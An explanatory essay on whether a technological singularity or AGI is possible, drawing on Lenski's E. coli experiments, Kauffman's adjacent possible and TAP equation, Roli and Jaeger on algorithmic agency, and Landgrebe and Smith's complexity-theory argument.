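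According to Van Hofwegen and colleagues, daily transfers had delayed the trait. Extra copies of a gene are a burden to maintain, and in Lenski's flasks they helped only in the few hours between the end of the glucose and the next transfer. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016) raised the same possibility, which they called intermittent selection, in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, a commentary in the same journal. Lenski's strain also has a small deletion in a gene that helps *E. coli* recover succinate, a nutrient it loses when it takes in citrate, so the strain needed an extra mutation to use citrate efficiently.

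Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, conclude that the trait was not contingent at all. They estimate that both necessary changes occur in about one cell in 100 trillion. Lenski's populations had produced roughly 100 trillion cells by generation 33,000, so one success is about what that rate predicts. At that rate, the 17 trillion early cells in the replays should have yielded no successes, so the early failures alone are weak evidence of contingency. However, a constant rate cannot explain why later bacteria did significantly better in the same tests. Minnich and Hovde also say that if Lenski had started with the K-12 strain, all twelve populations would probably have quickly evolved to use citrate. But the result would then depend on which strain he happened to choose in 1988, which is itself an example of contingency.

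Lenski and Blount accepted the new experiments but not the conclusions. Sandwalk's *An Intelligent Design Creationist disputes the evolution of citrate utilization* (2016) quotes their reply that faster evolution under other conditions doesn't make the trait any less rare under the original ones. The blog also notes that Minnich is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. This connection matters for the 2016 paper's claim that no new genetic information had evolved, but it doesn't affect the count of 46 mutants. Blount and Lenski compare the claim to saying that *On the Origin of Species* contained nothing new because its words were already in other books.

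The two sets of results are consistent. Whether a useful trait appeared within tens of thousands of generations depended on an accident of history when selection was weak, but the same trait appeared repeatedly when selection was strong. AI research looks much more like strong selection, because companies and governments spend heavily on making machines more capable and keep whatever works.

But strong selection had limits too. When Van Hofwegen and colleagues deleted the gene for the citrate carrier, none of the bacteria evolved the ability to use citrate. When they instead deleted the gene for recovering succinate, a single citrate user emerged, after 134 days. Selection worked quickly because the parts were already in the cell and needed only a few changes. The dispute about AI is whether today's methods already contain the parts of a machine that surpasses its designers, and no experiment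 on bacteria can settle that.

### Kelly's objection to the ladder

Kevin Kelly uses evolution against the singularity in another way. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he disputes the idea that minds can be ranked. Biologists draw evolution as a branching tree, not as the ladder from fish to reptiles to mammals to humans that people often picture. Kelly prefers a circular version of the tree, with the earliest life at the centre and all living species around the rim. Cockroaches, ferns and humans each have an unbroken line of ancestors going back three billion years, so they are equally evolved.

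Kelly thinks intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale either. He asks readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel, and says that no scientific ranking exists. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is poor at much else. On this view, intelligence is a mixture of many abilities that can vary separately, so "smarter than humans" would have no clear meaning. Kelly also cites the engineering principle that no design can be the best at everything, and concludes that specialized minds will outperform a general-purpose one at each particular task. He therefore expects a great variety of strange new minds instead of one that surpasses ours.

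The missing ladder is a good argument against reading the history of life as a climb towards intelligence, and so against the biological half of Kurzweil's law. It also weakens Good's original wording, which described a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. But Good's argument works without that wording. A machine that could not recognize a face or find an acorn might still be better than people at AI research, which is the ability the feedback loop needs. If specialists always beat generalists, as Kelly says, then the best AI researcher should be a machine built for AI research. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which can in turn create a greater one.

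Chalmers had already restated the argument so that it does not require a single scale of intelligence. His version requires only that some ability helps a system build other systems with more of the same ability, and that this ability correlates with others we care about. Kelly can still dispute the correlation. If the abilities vary independently, this process might produce machines that are very good at designing their successors but not much better than today's at medicine, politics or war. Human affairs could then continue much as before. Research also draws on several abilities, such as writing programs, choosing problems and judging results, and a machine that was weak in one of them would still depend on people for it.

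### Do inventions depend on chance as species do?

Even if Gould was right about animals, technology might be more predictable, because accident plays a smaller role in it than in biological evolution. The French biologist François Jacob, whom Lenski and Blount quote in their reply, compared natural selection to a tinkerer who makes something workable from whatever is lying around, without knowing what it will be. Engineers usually know what they are trying to make, and they can keep working on a problem through repeated failures, each of which would have ended a lineage of animals.

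Engineers also routinely copy one another, through journals, patents, reverse engineering and hiring each other's staff, so an unlikely discovery needs to happen only once to become widely available. Lenski's twelve populations of *E. coli* could not exchange genes, so when one evolved the ability to use citrate, the other eleven could not acquire it from that one. Outside the laboratory, some *E. coli* did gain this ability in one step, by taking in loops of DNA from other bacteria.

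Many discoveries are made more than once. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary elements, someone will put them together. The sociologist Robert Merton, who had studied 264 cases of multiple discovery with Elinor Barber, went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961). He suspected that discoveries credited to one person would usually have been made by others too, if those rivals had not stopped work when they saw the first publication.

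These lists do not show that every invention within reach gets made, because they leave out any that everybody missed. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. About 264 apples will have two or more hands on them, which looks like a great deal of simultaneous discovery, but about 368 will have none. If we extend his example so that another thousand people reach for the same apples every year, only about seven will remain untouched after five years. Chance then has a large effect on when someone picks a particular apple but very little effect on whether anyone ever does.

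When several people independently invent the same thing, it is evidence that an invention within reach will be made before long. It doesn't show whether an intelligence explosion is within reach. Many people tried to build a perpetual motion machine, and none succeeded.

The inventors on these lists were not really independent either. Bell and Gray had the same telegraph equipment and the same science, so they resemble Lenski's populations, which shared a recent ancestor, more than separate replays of history. Rival AI laboratories have even more in common. If their shared methods can lead to machines that outdo human researchers, several laboratories will probably build them at around the same time, but if the methods cannot, the laboratories may all stop making progress at the same point.

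### Typewriters and lock-in

The best argument that chance shapes technology comes from economists. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Brian Arthur modelled a market with two technologies that both become more useful as more people adopt them. Half of the customers initially prefer the first and half the second, and they arrive in random order. If several customers who prefer the first happen to arrive early, its larger number of users makes it more attractive to the next customer. Once its lead is big enough, every new customer chooses it, including those who would have preferred the second. The technology that wins may serve everybody worse in the long run than the other would have.

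Paul David described a real example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The QWERTY keyboard layout dates from the 1870s, when typewriters had metal arms that jammed if neighbouring ones struck in quick succession. Typists learned the layout, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned on those machines. The layout survived long after the jamming arms had gone. David cited US Navy tests from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on August Dvorak's rival layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

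Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the Navy tests were poorly controlled and that Dvorak, then a naval officer, was probably involved in them. A more careful government study in 1956 found no advantage in retraining. They also argued that early typewriter makers competed hard, so a much better layout would have had a chance to succeed. Their reply seriously weakens the claim that the world is stuck with a bad keyboard, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that the layout was partly an accident, because several other arrangements would have served about as well.

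Either way, accident decided the arrangement of the letters, and typewriters would still have existed if a different layout had won. To use lock-in against the singularity, a skeptic would have to argue that AI researchers could commit to a design that can never exceed human abilities, and that the cost of abandoning the chips, software and training built around it would keep everyone from trying another. This could happen for a while, but it is harder to believe over a long period, because a laboratory that found a better design would gain much more than the maker of a slightly faster keyboard.

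### An urn with two colours

A model named after the mathematician George Pólya helps clarify what contingency does and doesn't imply. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and keeps repeating this.

The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn now has two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of drawing red twice is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3, and the chance of drawing blue twice is the same. The remaining 1/3 is the chance of drawing one of each, in either order. So after two draws the urn is equally likely to contain one, two or three red balls out of four. Similarly, after 100 draws the urn holds 102 balls, and every number of red balls from 1 to 101 has the same probability, 1/101.

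Early draws matter most. The first draw moves the red share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The share settles in every run, but at very different levels from run to run, and nobody can tell at the start what the level will be. Arthur used more general versions of this urn to study how technologies capture markets.

After 100 draws, the urn holds 102 balls in every run, whatever their colours. The path of each run depends on chance, but only some facts about the outcome do, so the total can be predicted even though the mix of colours can't.

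Much about the future of AI is probably like the colours, including which company or country leads, which designs succeed and in what year. A skeptic has good reason to say that these depend on too many accidents to forecast. Whether machines ever surpass human researchers could be like the total, which comes out the same by many routes. It could also be like a run that ends more than 90% red, which happens in 10 of the 101 equally likely cases, or about 10% of the time. We can call such a run unlikely because we know the rules and can count the cases. Gould's argument doesn't provide a way to make a similar count for technology, so the contingency of evolution does not by itself show that a singularity is improbable.

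Believers in the singularity have a similar problem. The total number of balls is certain only because the rules require adding one after every draw, and nobody has shown that technology follows such a rule. Vinge's claim that competition will always push automation forward would be one if it were true. Unlike the urn process, a real process can also stop. Finally, both colours are in the urn from the beginning, whereas the biologist Stuart Kauffman argues that evolution keeps producing possibilities that nobody could have listed in advance.

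## If new evolutionary possibilities cannot be listed in advance, is a singularity impossible?

Gould argued that accidents decide which of evolution's possible outcomes happens, whereas Kauffman denies that anyone could say beforehand what those outcomes are. He made the biological argument with two mathematicians in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012). They concluded that no law determines the course of evolution. Ten years later, Kauffman and two other colleagues extended the argument to computers and concluded that today's kind of AI can never become AGI. If they are right, a singularity cannot happen in the way usually proposed.

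### Why evolution has no fixed list of variables

Physicists begin a prediction by specifying what can vary. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, gives the example of seven balls on a billiard table. The variables are the position and momentum of each ball, and the edges of the table limit where the balls can go. The system's phase space is the set of all possible combinations of these positions and momenta. A physicist can use the starting values and Newton's laws to deduce where every ball will go. Longo and his co-authors say that the laws "entail" the result, as the premises of an argument entail its conclusion.

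Physicists can know the phase space even when they can't predict the result. Three bodies that attract one another by gravity can move chaotically, so that a tiny error in the starting values ruins a long-range forecast, but the variables are still the bodies' positions and momenta. Someone who throws a die doesn't know which number will come up but knows the six possibilities.

According to Longo and colleagues, evolution has no such fixed space. Their main example is the swim bladder, a sac that keeps a fish from sinking or rising. It evolved from the lungs of early fish. Water got into some of these lungs, and a sac that held both air and water happened to be useful for controlling buoyancy. A biologist studying those fish beforehand would have measured how well their lungs took in oxygen and had no reason to include buoyancy among the variables. Similarly, bones in the jaws of early vertebrates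 became the small bones of the middle ear.

Once the swim bladder existed, a worm could evolve to live only in swim bladders, although natural selection did not favour bladders for their ability to house worms. The authors say that the bladder "enables" the worm's evolution but does not cause it. They think nobody could name all the new uses that parts of the human body might acquire through evolution in the next three million years, and conclude that "we do not even know what 'can' happen".

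Kauffman calls the set of things within reach at a given moment the "adjacent possible". *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) quotes his original chemical definition, in which the adjacent possible consists of the molecules that do not yet exist but are one reaction away from those that do. In evolution, swim bladders became part of the adjacent possible once fish had lungs, and worms that live in swim bladders became part of it once fish had swim bladders.

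Kauffman argues that economies work the same way. He tells of a man in a tiny Tokyo apartment who scanned his 2,000 books into an iPad, sold the paper copies, and started a business doing this for other people. The business depended on crowded housing, book collections and the iPad, which Apple had surely not designed for this purpose. An economist who had tried to list all the uses of tablet computers in advance would probably have missed this one.

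### A limit on forecasts

Our inability to list new possibilities in advance is a better reason to doubt detailed forecasts than a long list of unmeasured factors, because more measurement would not fix it. A forecaster in 1900 could not have estimated the number of websites in 2000, because the concept of a website did not exist. In *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, Pessoa (2024) makes a related criticism of brain models that assume a fixed set of possible states, and calls for more flexible mathematical and computational methods.

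But the argument makes it harder both to predict a singularity and to call one improbable. Longo and colleagues point out that we can calculate the odds for a die only because we know its six outcomes. If nobody can list the courses technology might take, nobody can calculate what share of them lead to a singularity. A forecaster can still estimate the probability that machines will surpass human researchers by 2100, but she can't base that estimate on a count of possibilities and has to rely on judgement.

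Kauffman himself thinks that some broad features of such systems are predictable. Suppose we scatter a large number of dots on a page and join random pairs with lines. At first there are only small clusters. Once there are more than half as many lines as dots, one giant cluster forms, whichever dots we happened to join. Kauffman calls regularities like this "formal cause laws", and he uses a similar model, which he admits is extremely simple, to explain why some economies keep generating new kinds of goods while others do not. He doesn't conclude from unpredictable details that nothing about the whole can be predicted, and an intelligence explosion might be a feature of the whole.

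The lack of an entailing law also does not mean that something cannot happen. Longo and colleagues argue that no law entailed swim bladders, ears or human intelligence, yet all of them exist. They write that such a law is "not necessary for extraordinary complexity to arise and thrive". They add that evolution is not simply random, since octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved very similar eyes.

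Their argument does remove any guarantee of a singularity. The universe could not make every possible protein of 200 amino acids even in many times its present age, so most complex things will never exist, and a superintelligent machine might be one of them. This is a problem for Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, but not for Good's argument.

### Kauffman's equation for runaway novelty

Kauffman has also helped to develop a model of the adjacent possible in which novelty explodes. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a simple formula for the number of things in a system, such as species, tools or ideas (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible"):

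M(t+1) = (1 − μ)M(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of things at step t, and μ is the share that die out or become obsolete at each step. C(M(t), i) is the number of ways to choose i of the existing things, and αᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new. The sum runs from pairs (i = 2) up to a combination of all M(t) things.

If every combination works and nothing dies out, a world that starts with two things has 3 after one step, then 7, then 127, and then about 10³⁸. Each new thing at least doubles the number of possible combinations, so the wait for the next one falls by at least half. The intervals in Chalmers's "speed explosion" shrink in the same way. With a success rate of 1%, the total barely grows for a long time, but it still passes 10 billion after 85 steps.

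Loss can prevent the explosion. In the same example, if 0.1% of things disappear at each step, the explosion comes only slightly later, after 94 steps. If 1% disappear, which is above the threshold of 0.5%, the explosion never comes and the system dies out. The equation therefore permits both runaway growth and collapse, and someone would have to measure the success rate and the rate of loss to know which to expect.

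Cortês and colleagues suggest that the equation may apply to the "Technological Singularity", by which they mean a sharp peak in humanity's effect on its environment. So one of the scientists who argue that evolution's possibilities cannot be listed in advance also thinks they may multiply explosively. These views are compatible because a model can represent the number of new things without specifying what they are.

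However, the equation is weak evidence that a singularity will happen. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fit versions of it to two lists of milestones in the history of life and civilization, and the curves reach infinity in 2029 and 2027. They warn against using the fits for long-term prediction. The infinity appears only when time is treated as continuous. If the system moves in separate steps, as the original equation assumes, the total is finite at every date. Their data on US patents show roughly exponential growth since about 1860, which is slower than the explosion in the basic model. That does not rule out a later explosion, because in one variant that Cortês and colleagues studied, growth is almost perfectly exponential until shortly before the explosion.

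The equation also counts things without regard to what they can do. A million new phone case designs would raise the total without bringing anyone closer to a machine that can do research, so the case against such a machine needs a separate argument.

### From unlisted uses to the limits of algorithms

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, offer one. They define an algorithm broadly, as any process that can run on a universal Turing machine, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. This includes neural networks and the software that controls robots. Their reasoning has six steps:

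1. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals, using common sense and coping with ambiguity, as well as reasoning and learning.
2. These abilities depend on finding and using "affordances", the psychologist James Gibson's term for what an environment offers an agent. A step affords climbing, for example.
3. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, or deduce one use from another.
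4. An algorithm can only make deductions from the objects, properties and rules that its program and data define, so it cannot find a use that these do not already imply.
5. Organisms can find such uses, because they have goals of their own and some features of the world therefore matter to them.
6. Algorithmic AI therefore cannot become AGI.

The paper compares a program's world to a set of Lego bricks. The bricks may fit together in a vast number of ways, but the maker has fixed how they connect. A child with scissors and sticky tape can join them in ways the maker never considered. The paper argues that an algorithm can only rearrange the bricks, while an organism can also use the tape.

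Step 3 draws on an older example of Kauffman's, the screwdriver. It can turn screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. Kauffman says its uses are indefinite in number and have no natural order. He infers that no algorithm can list them all or, in general, search for a new one.

A program can list uses even if they have no natural order. Any use that someone can describe in English is a finite string of characters, and a program can print every finite string, starting with the shortest. Every describable use of a screwdriver would eventually appear, along with far more nonsense. Longo and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that new functions may need new words, and that a sentence about hearing would have meant nothing before there were ears. But the difficulty then is recognizing which uses work, not listing them, and trying a use is often enough to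 find out.

Finding one new use is also much easier than listing them all. In mathematics, a problem is uncomputable if no program can give the right answer in every case. The best-known example is deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, but programs can do this correctly for many particular programs. People cannot list every use of a screwdriver either, yet they find new ones, so finding a new use does not require a complete list.

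Step 4 is stronger, because a program that cannot represent some property of an object cannot reason about that property. The authors use the example of an engine block, which can serve as a paperweight or crack open a coconut. They are right that an algorithm cannot deduce the second use from the first, but it doesn't need to. As they acknowledge, a program could work out that the block will crack coconuts if it knows that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break brittle things and that coconuts are brittle. A few general properties such as weight, hardness and shape can imply an enormous number of uses, including many that no programmer thought of.

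Some programs have even exploited a property that their designers had not included. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment in which an evolutionary program connected real transistors in different ways to find a circuit that produced an oscillating signal. One circuit used the wiring of the circuit board as an aerial and picked up radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating the signal itself. The program had no information about radio. It found this solution by trying physical circuits, measuring their output and keeping the ones that scored well.

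Roli and colleagues anticipate successes of this kind. A robot moving at random might hit the engine block and discover that it is hard, they say, but it would not know that hardness was worth remembering. If the task took several steps and only the last produced a reward, the robot could succeed only by luck. This is a difficulty for machine learning, but evolution faces it too. Lenski's bacteria became able to use citrate without foresight, through earlier mutations that had spread for unrelated reasons.

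The authors also answer that a learning program pursues a goal that somebody else chose. Bird and Layzell set their program the goal of producing an oscillating signal, and it had no goals of its own. With this answer, the authors give up the claim that algorithms cannot find unlisted uses, at least when people supply the goal. Their argument then depends on step 5 and on whether a machine must have its own goals.

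### Jaeger on life and agency

The biologist Johannes Jaeger, one of the three authors, develops this part of the argument in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), where he traces agency to the way organisms make themselves. A cell produces its own proteins and membranes. The proteins can fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell is carefully regulated, which the cell does by controlling what passes through its membrane. Each part helps to produce the others, and the cell stops working if it does not keep rebuilding itself. Jaeger argues that this gives every organism the goal of staying alive, which nobody assigned to it.

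A program does not build the computer it runs on or do any work to keep existing, and it performs just as well after being stored, erased and reloaded. Jaeger therefore thinks that it has nothing at stake and that its goals always come from people. He adds that a program exists in a "small world", where its code and data define every problem. Organisms live in a "large world", where they must first work out which problems matter, as even a bacterium does when it tells food from poison.

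Jaeger calls AGI "extremely unlikely" within the current framework, though he does not quite claim that artificial agency is impossible. He grants that software can imitate self-manufacture, as von Neumann's self-reproducing automata did, but doubts that an imitation would have all the abilities of the original. If anyone ever creates AGI, he expects it to come from a biology laboratory.

His account is a reasonable explanation of why organisms have goals. It does not establish that self-manufacture is the only possible source of goals, because every example of agency he accepts is alive, and we can't infer from living things alone what non-living things could do. Roli and colleagues give a further reason, that the inputs to an AI system entirely determine its outputs. But a trained neural network's output also depends on its internal state, which is why two networks can answer the same question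 differently. Roli and colleagues could reply that this state came from training that people designed, but an organism's internal state also came from outside, through its ancestors and surroundings.

More important for the singularity, Good's argument does not require a machine to have goals of its own. If a company tells a machine to design a better one, and it succeeds, the feedback loop has begun. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outperform people at particular cognitive tasks, but he thinks they cannot match us where the problem is unclear. Some AI research is well defined, such as making a program run faster without changing its results, but choosing which ideas deserve a year of work is not. If machines could never make such choices, people would have to make them, which would limit the speed of the feedback loop.

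This version of the objection bears most directly on an intelligence explosion, and it implies a slower process rather than none. People who work with the machines could also supply the agency that the machines lack. Vinge listed close links between computers and their users as a possible route to superhuman intelligence, and Jaeger's argument does not rule it out.

Roli and colleagues discuss another objection, which they call "quite serious". If nobody could distinguish real agency from a sophisticated imitation, their argument might have no practical importance. They reply that their account of agency explains more, including how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for a biologist to prefer their account, but it would make little difference to whether a singularity happens. If a machine imitated a team of AI researchers well enough to produce the same results,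 the next machine it built would be as good as one built by a real team.

### Can a computer keep producing novelty?

Evolution produced human intelligence without any law requiring it, which suggests that an undirected search might also produce it in a computer. *AI-GAs* (2019), which proposes creating general AI through algorithms that generate their own challenges, makes this argument. It describes Darwinian evolution as a "remarkably simple algorithm" that never aimed at intelligence. Gazelles created an opportunity for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microbes inside them. A program that kept inventing new environments, and agents able to cope with them, might eventually produce general intelligence in the same way.

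Roli and colleagues reject the comparison because they do not think evolution is an algorithm. They think evolution keeps producing novelty only because organisms are agents that find new opportunities, so a simulation without real agents must eventually stop producing it. They cite Avida, a program in which digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete. Some of these organisms evolved into parasites that fed on others, which can surprise an observer. But Roli and colleagues say that every food source in Avida was one its designers had made usable, and that all such simulations so far have stopped growing more complex at some point.

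This record supports their view, but it has other possible explanations. Avida's world is tiny and simple compared with the Earth, where evolution has had billions of years to work. A simulation might stall because its environment has little left to discover. A program connected to the physical world, like the one that found the radio circuit, does not have that limitation. An intelligence explosion would also need only enough novelty for machines to overtake human researchers, not an endless supply. The failure of simulations to match the whole of evolution does not show whether that much novelty is out of reach.

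The authors take a milder position on the singularity than on AGI. They say they are sympathetic to a scenario in which AI systems take over the design of AI, but not to forecasts that simply extend current abilities. They regard the future as open and limit their claim to systems based on Turing machines. They think robots made from living cells might escape this limit, and that such robots could be dangerous because they would choose their own goals. So even if their argument were sound, it would exclude only one kind of machine.

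That kind includes almost everything that AI companies now build, so the claim would still matter a great deal if true. Establishing it would require identifying a task in AI research that an organism can do and an algorithm cannot, even when people provide the goal. Showing that no one can list all the uses of a screwdriver does not identify such a task. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith look for a barrier in the mathematics of complex systems instead.

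## Do complexity theory and computational complexity rule out human-level AI?

Some researchers have used two branches of mathematics with similar names to argue that human-level AI is impossible. Complexity theory is the study of complex systems, such as brains and economies. Landgrebe and Smith use it in their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, to argue that nobody can ever build AGI. Computational complexity is the study of how many steps a computer needs to solve a problem. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues use it to argue that no machine can learn to behave like a human in any practical amount of time. Either argument, if correct, would be enough to support a claim of impossibility.

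### From the brain to the singularity

Landgrebe and Smith, an AI entrepreneur and a philosopher, define AGI as AI that at least equals human intelligence, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. They think engineers could build it only by emulating the human brain and nervous system in software. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour. They hold that nobody can make such a model of any complex system, and the brain is a complex system, so they conclude that AGI is impossible.

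They then extend the argument to the singularity, which would require a machine that can engineer a more intelligent one. They say this machine would at first need people to help it achieve a series of very complex goals, so it would have to communicate persuasively, which only an AGI could do. This extension is weaker than the main argument, because a company that built a machine to design better machines would already want it to succeed and would supply the chips and electricity without being persuaded.

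Landgrebe and Smith claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, meaning that mathematics rules out a solution. They distinguish this from physical impossibility, where something would break a law of physics, and technical impossibility, where today's technology can't do it. Their example of technical impossibility is controlled nuclear fusion that yields more energy than it uses. In December 2022, the US National Ignition Facility got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the target, though much less than the lasers had consumed. Technical progress like this could not overcome a mathematical impossibility.

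### Seven marks of a complex system

The book contrasts complex systems with "logic systems", such as computers, which follow strict rules and whose behavior engineers can predict almost exactly. The philosopher Jonathan Simon lists the book's seven marks of a complex system in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023). The table adds an example of each.

| Mark | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
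| Evolutionary character | Parts, kinds of parts and ways of interacting come and go | New kinds of financial product enter a stock market |
| Element-dependent interactions | Parts of different kinds interact in different ways | Each type of protein in a cell has its own job |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once | Gravity and electrical forces both affect the flow of blood |
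| Non-ergodicity | Averages over possible states do not reveal how the system will develop | The betting game described below |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling down | Sunlight keeps the weather moving |
| Context-dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps shifting | Food becomes part of the animal that eats it |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start can become large later | A tiny error ruins a long-range weather forecast |

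Non-ergodicity is the least familiar of these. Suppose a player starts with £100 and tosses a coin 100 times. Each head increases the player's money by 50%, and each tail reduces it by 40%. On average, a toss multiplies the money by 1.05, so the average final amount over all possible games is about £13,000. But a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails ends up with about 50 pence, because a head and a tail together multiply the money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. A few extremely lucky games account for the high average, so it is almost useless for predicting what will happen to a typical player.

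The game also shows that a computer can simulate some non-ergodic systems. Nobody can predict a particular player's tosses, but a program a few lines long can generate games just like the real ones.

Changing statistics are a more serious problem for machine learning. A neural network learns from samples and works best when new cases resemble them. In a complex system, new kinds of behaviour can appear at any time, so past samples may not represent the future. Saba (2022), in a review of the book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, gives the example of self-driving cars. Once there are many of them, they may change how everyone drives, making the data that engineers collected earlier out of date.

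People face this difficulty too, and they deal with it by continuing to learn. Engineers can likewise retrain a network on new data. Face-recognition systems made many more errors when people began wearing masks in 2020, and their makers then trained new versions on masked faces. Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars since 2020 without first needing a model that predicts everything other drivers will do, though it operates only in areas it has prepared for.

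### How accurate must a model be?

Landgrebe and Smith say we can't have a "synoptic and adequate" model of a complex system. A synoptic model covers the whole system, not just a few aspects of it. Simon explains that an adequate model's predictions must be accurate enough for the task at hand. A weather model may be accurate enough for deciding whether to close an airport tonight but not for planning a picnic three weeks ahead. To show that no model is adequate for AGI, Landgrebe and Smith therefore have to establish how accurate an intelligent machine's predictions must be.

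Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, argues that Landgrebe and Smith set the standard too high. They say that inexact predictions are not enough for a machine that replaces people in complicated natural surroundings, and that self-driving cars must be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers are not that reliable. Rapaport would instead ask whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents in total than people do.

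Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demand perfection. In reply to Rapaport, they say nobody knows how to model, at any level of exactness, how even a parrot looking for food responds to a new situation. That may be true of what scientists currently know about parrots, but it does not establish how much a machine would have to predict to act intelligently.

Simon finds a related problem in an earlier paper, where the two authors argued that people cope with complex systems in their surroundings and that a machine could do so only with adequate models of those systems. Simon doubts that people cope as well as this suggests. They can't reliably predict hurricanes or stock market crashes, and computer models are among their best tools for dealing with hurricanes. If rough approximations are enough for people to count as coping, they should be enough for a machine. Otherwise, people don't cope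 either, and a machine could match human intelligence without coping.

The lack of an exact solution is often less of an obstacle than it sounds. One of the book's examples of mathematical impossibility is a general formula for the paths of several bodies that attract one another by gravity. NASA instead calculates the paths approximately, in small steps. Simon points to its DART mission, which in 2022 deliberately hit an asteroid about 160 metres wide, 11 million kilometres from Earth. The solar system is far more regular than a brain, so DART does not show that anyone can approximate a brain, only that a system without an exact solution can still have an adequate model.

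Landgrebe and Smith reply that even an approximation of a complex system is bound to fail, because its errors grow exponentially. This is a good reason to distrust long-range predictions, but errors grow only until someone corrects them. A forecast error that doubles every two days is only about 1.4 times as large after one day, and forecasters make new measurements every day. Drivers correct their predictions by watching the road constantly, and an intelligent machine with cameras could do the same.

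### The missing proof

Rapaport also argues that the book establishes at most a practical impossibility. Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, as an example of mathematical impossibility. Their own conclusion would require a proof like the one that no program can solve this problem. Suppose that a program H could always tell whether a program stops. Someone could then write a program that applies H to its own code, runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H would be wrong in both cases, so no such H can exist, whatever anyone discovers later.

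The book has no comparable proof about complex systems. It goes through the known kinds of mathematical model and argues that each one fails. Rapaport notes that it often limits its claims to "existing" or "known" mathematics, which leaves room for methods that nobody has invented yet. Saba finds most of the argument convincing but makes the same objection.

In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that overcoming the barriers would take a greater revolution in mathematics than the invention of calculus. In the book, he and Landgrebe call such a revolution impossible, partly because the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had concluded that nobody would ever achieve it. Rapaport replies that the opinion of great physicists is not a proof, and that prehistoric hunter-gatherers could not have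 imagined calculus either.

If AGI depends on an advance of that size, it could be centuries away. That would be a good argument that a singularity is implausible this century, though not that it is impossible. But AGI requires that advance only if engineers have to model the brain to build it.

### Copying a brain and matching its abilities

By Rapaport's definitions, one system simulates another if it produces the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also goes through the same steps. A pocket calculator gives the same answer to a long division problem as a schoolchild, but it doesn't copy what happens in the child's brain. Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can emulate the brain. But AGI requires only the results, and because human intelligence varies, a machine's results would only have to fall somewhere within the human range.

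Attempts to copy nervous systems have gone badly enough to support Landgrebe and Smith on emulation. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. The worm has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all their connections, yet nobody could model its behaviour. But by then computers had been beating the best human chess players for decades. If a machine had to emulate a brain to match its abilities, chess programs should have been much harder to build than an artificial worm.

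Landgrebe and Smith accept that machines can outperform people at narrow tasks such as board games. They would say that general intelligence is different. That may be true, but they then need to explain why someone who combines or extends these narrow abilities must eventually start copying the brain. They consider and reject other routes to AGI in the book, mostly because they think any machine would need models of complex systems. Their argument therefore still depends on how good those models have to be.

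Saba adds that people can build systems that they can't model. His example is programs that change their own instructions while running. No general method can predict what every such program will do, but an ordinary computer can run them. Neural networks are a more familiar case. Engineers choose a training procedure, which then adjusts billions of numbers inside the network. They know every arithmetical operation the network performs, but often can't tell what abilities it will have until they have trained and tested it.

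An engineer who builds a machine this way can't predict what it will do, and so can't guarantee that it will be safe. *Your Book Review* suggests that Landgrebe and Smith's argument may be a bigger problem for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, than for AI itself. On this reading, people might build intelligent machines but never be able to prove how they will behave.

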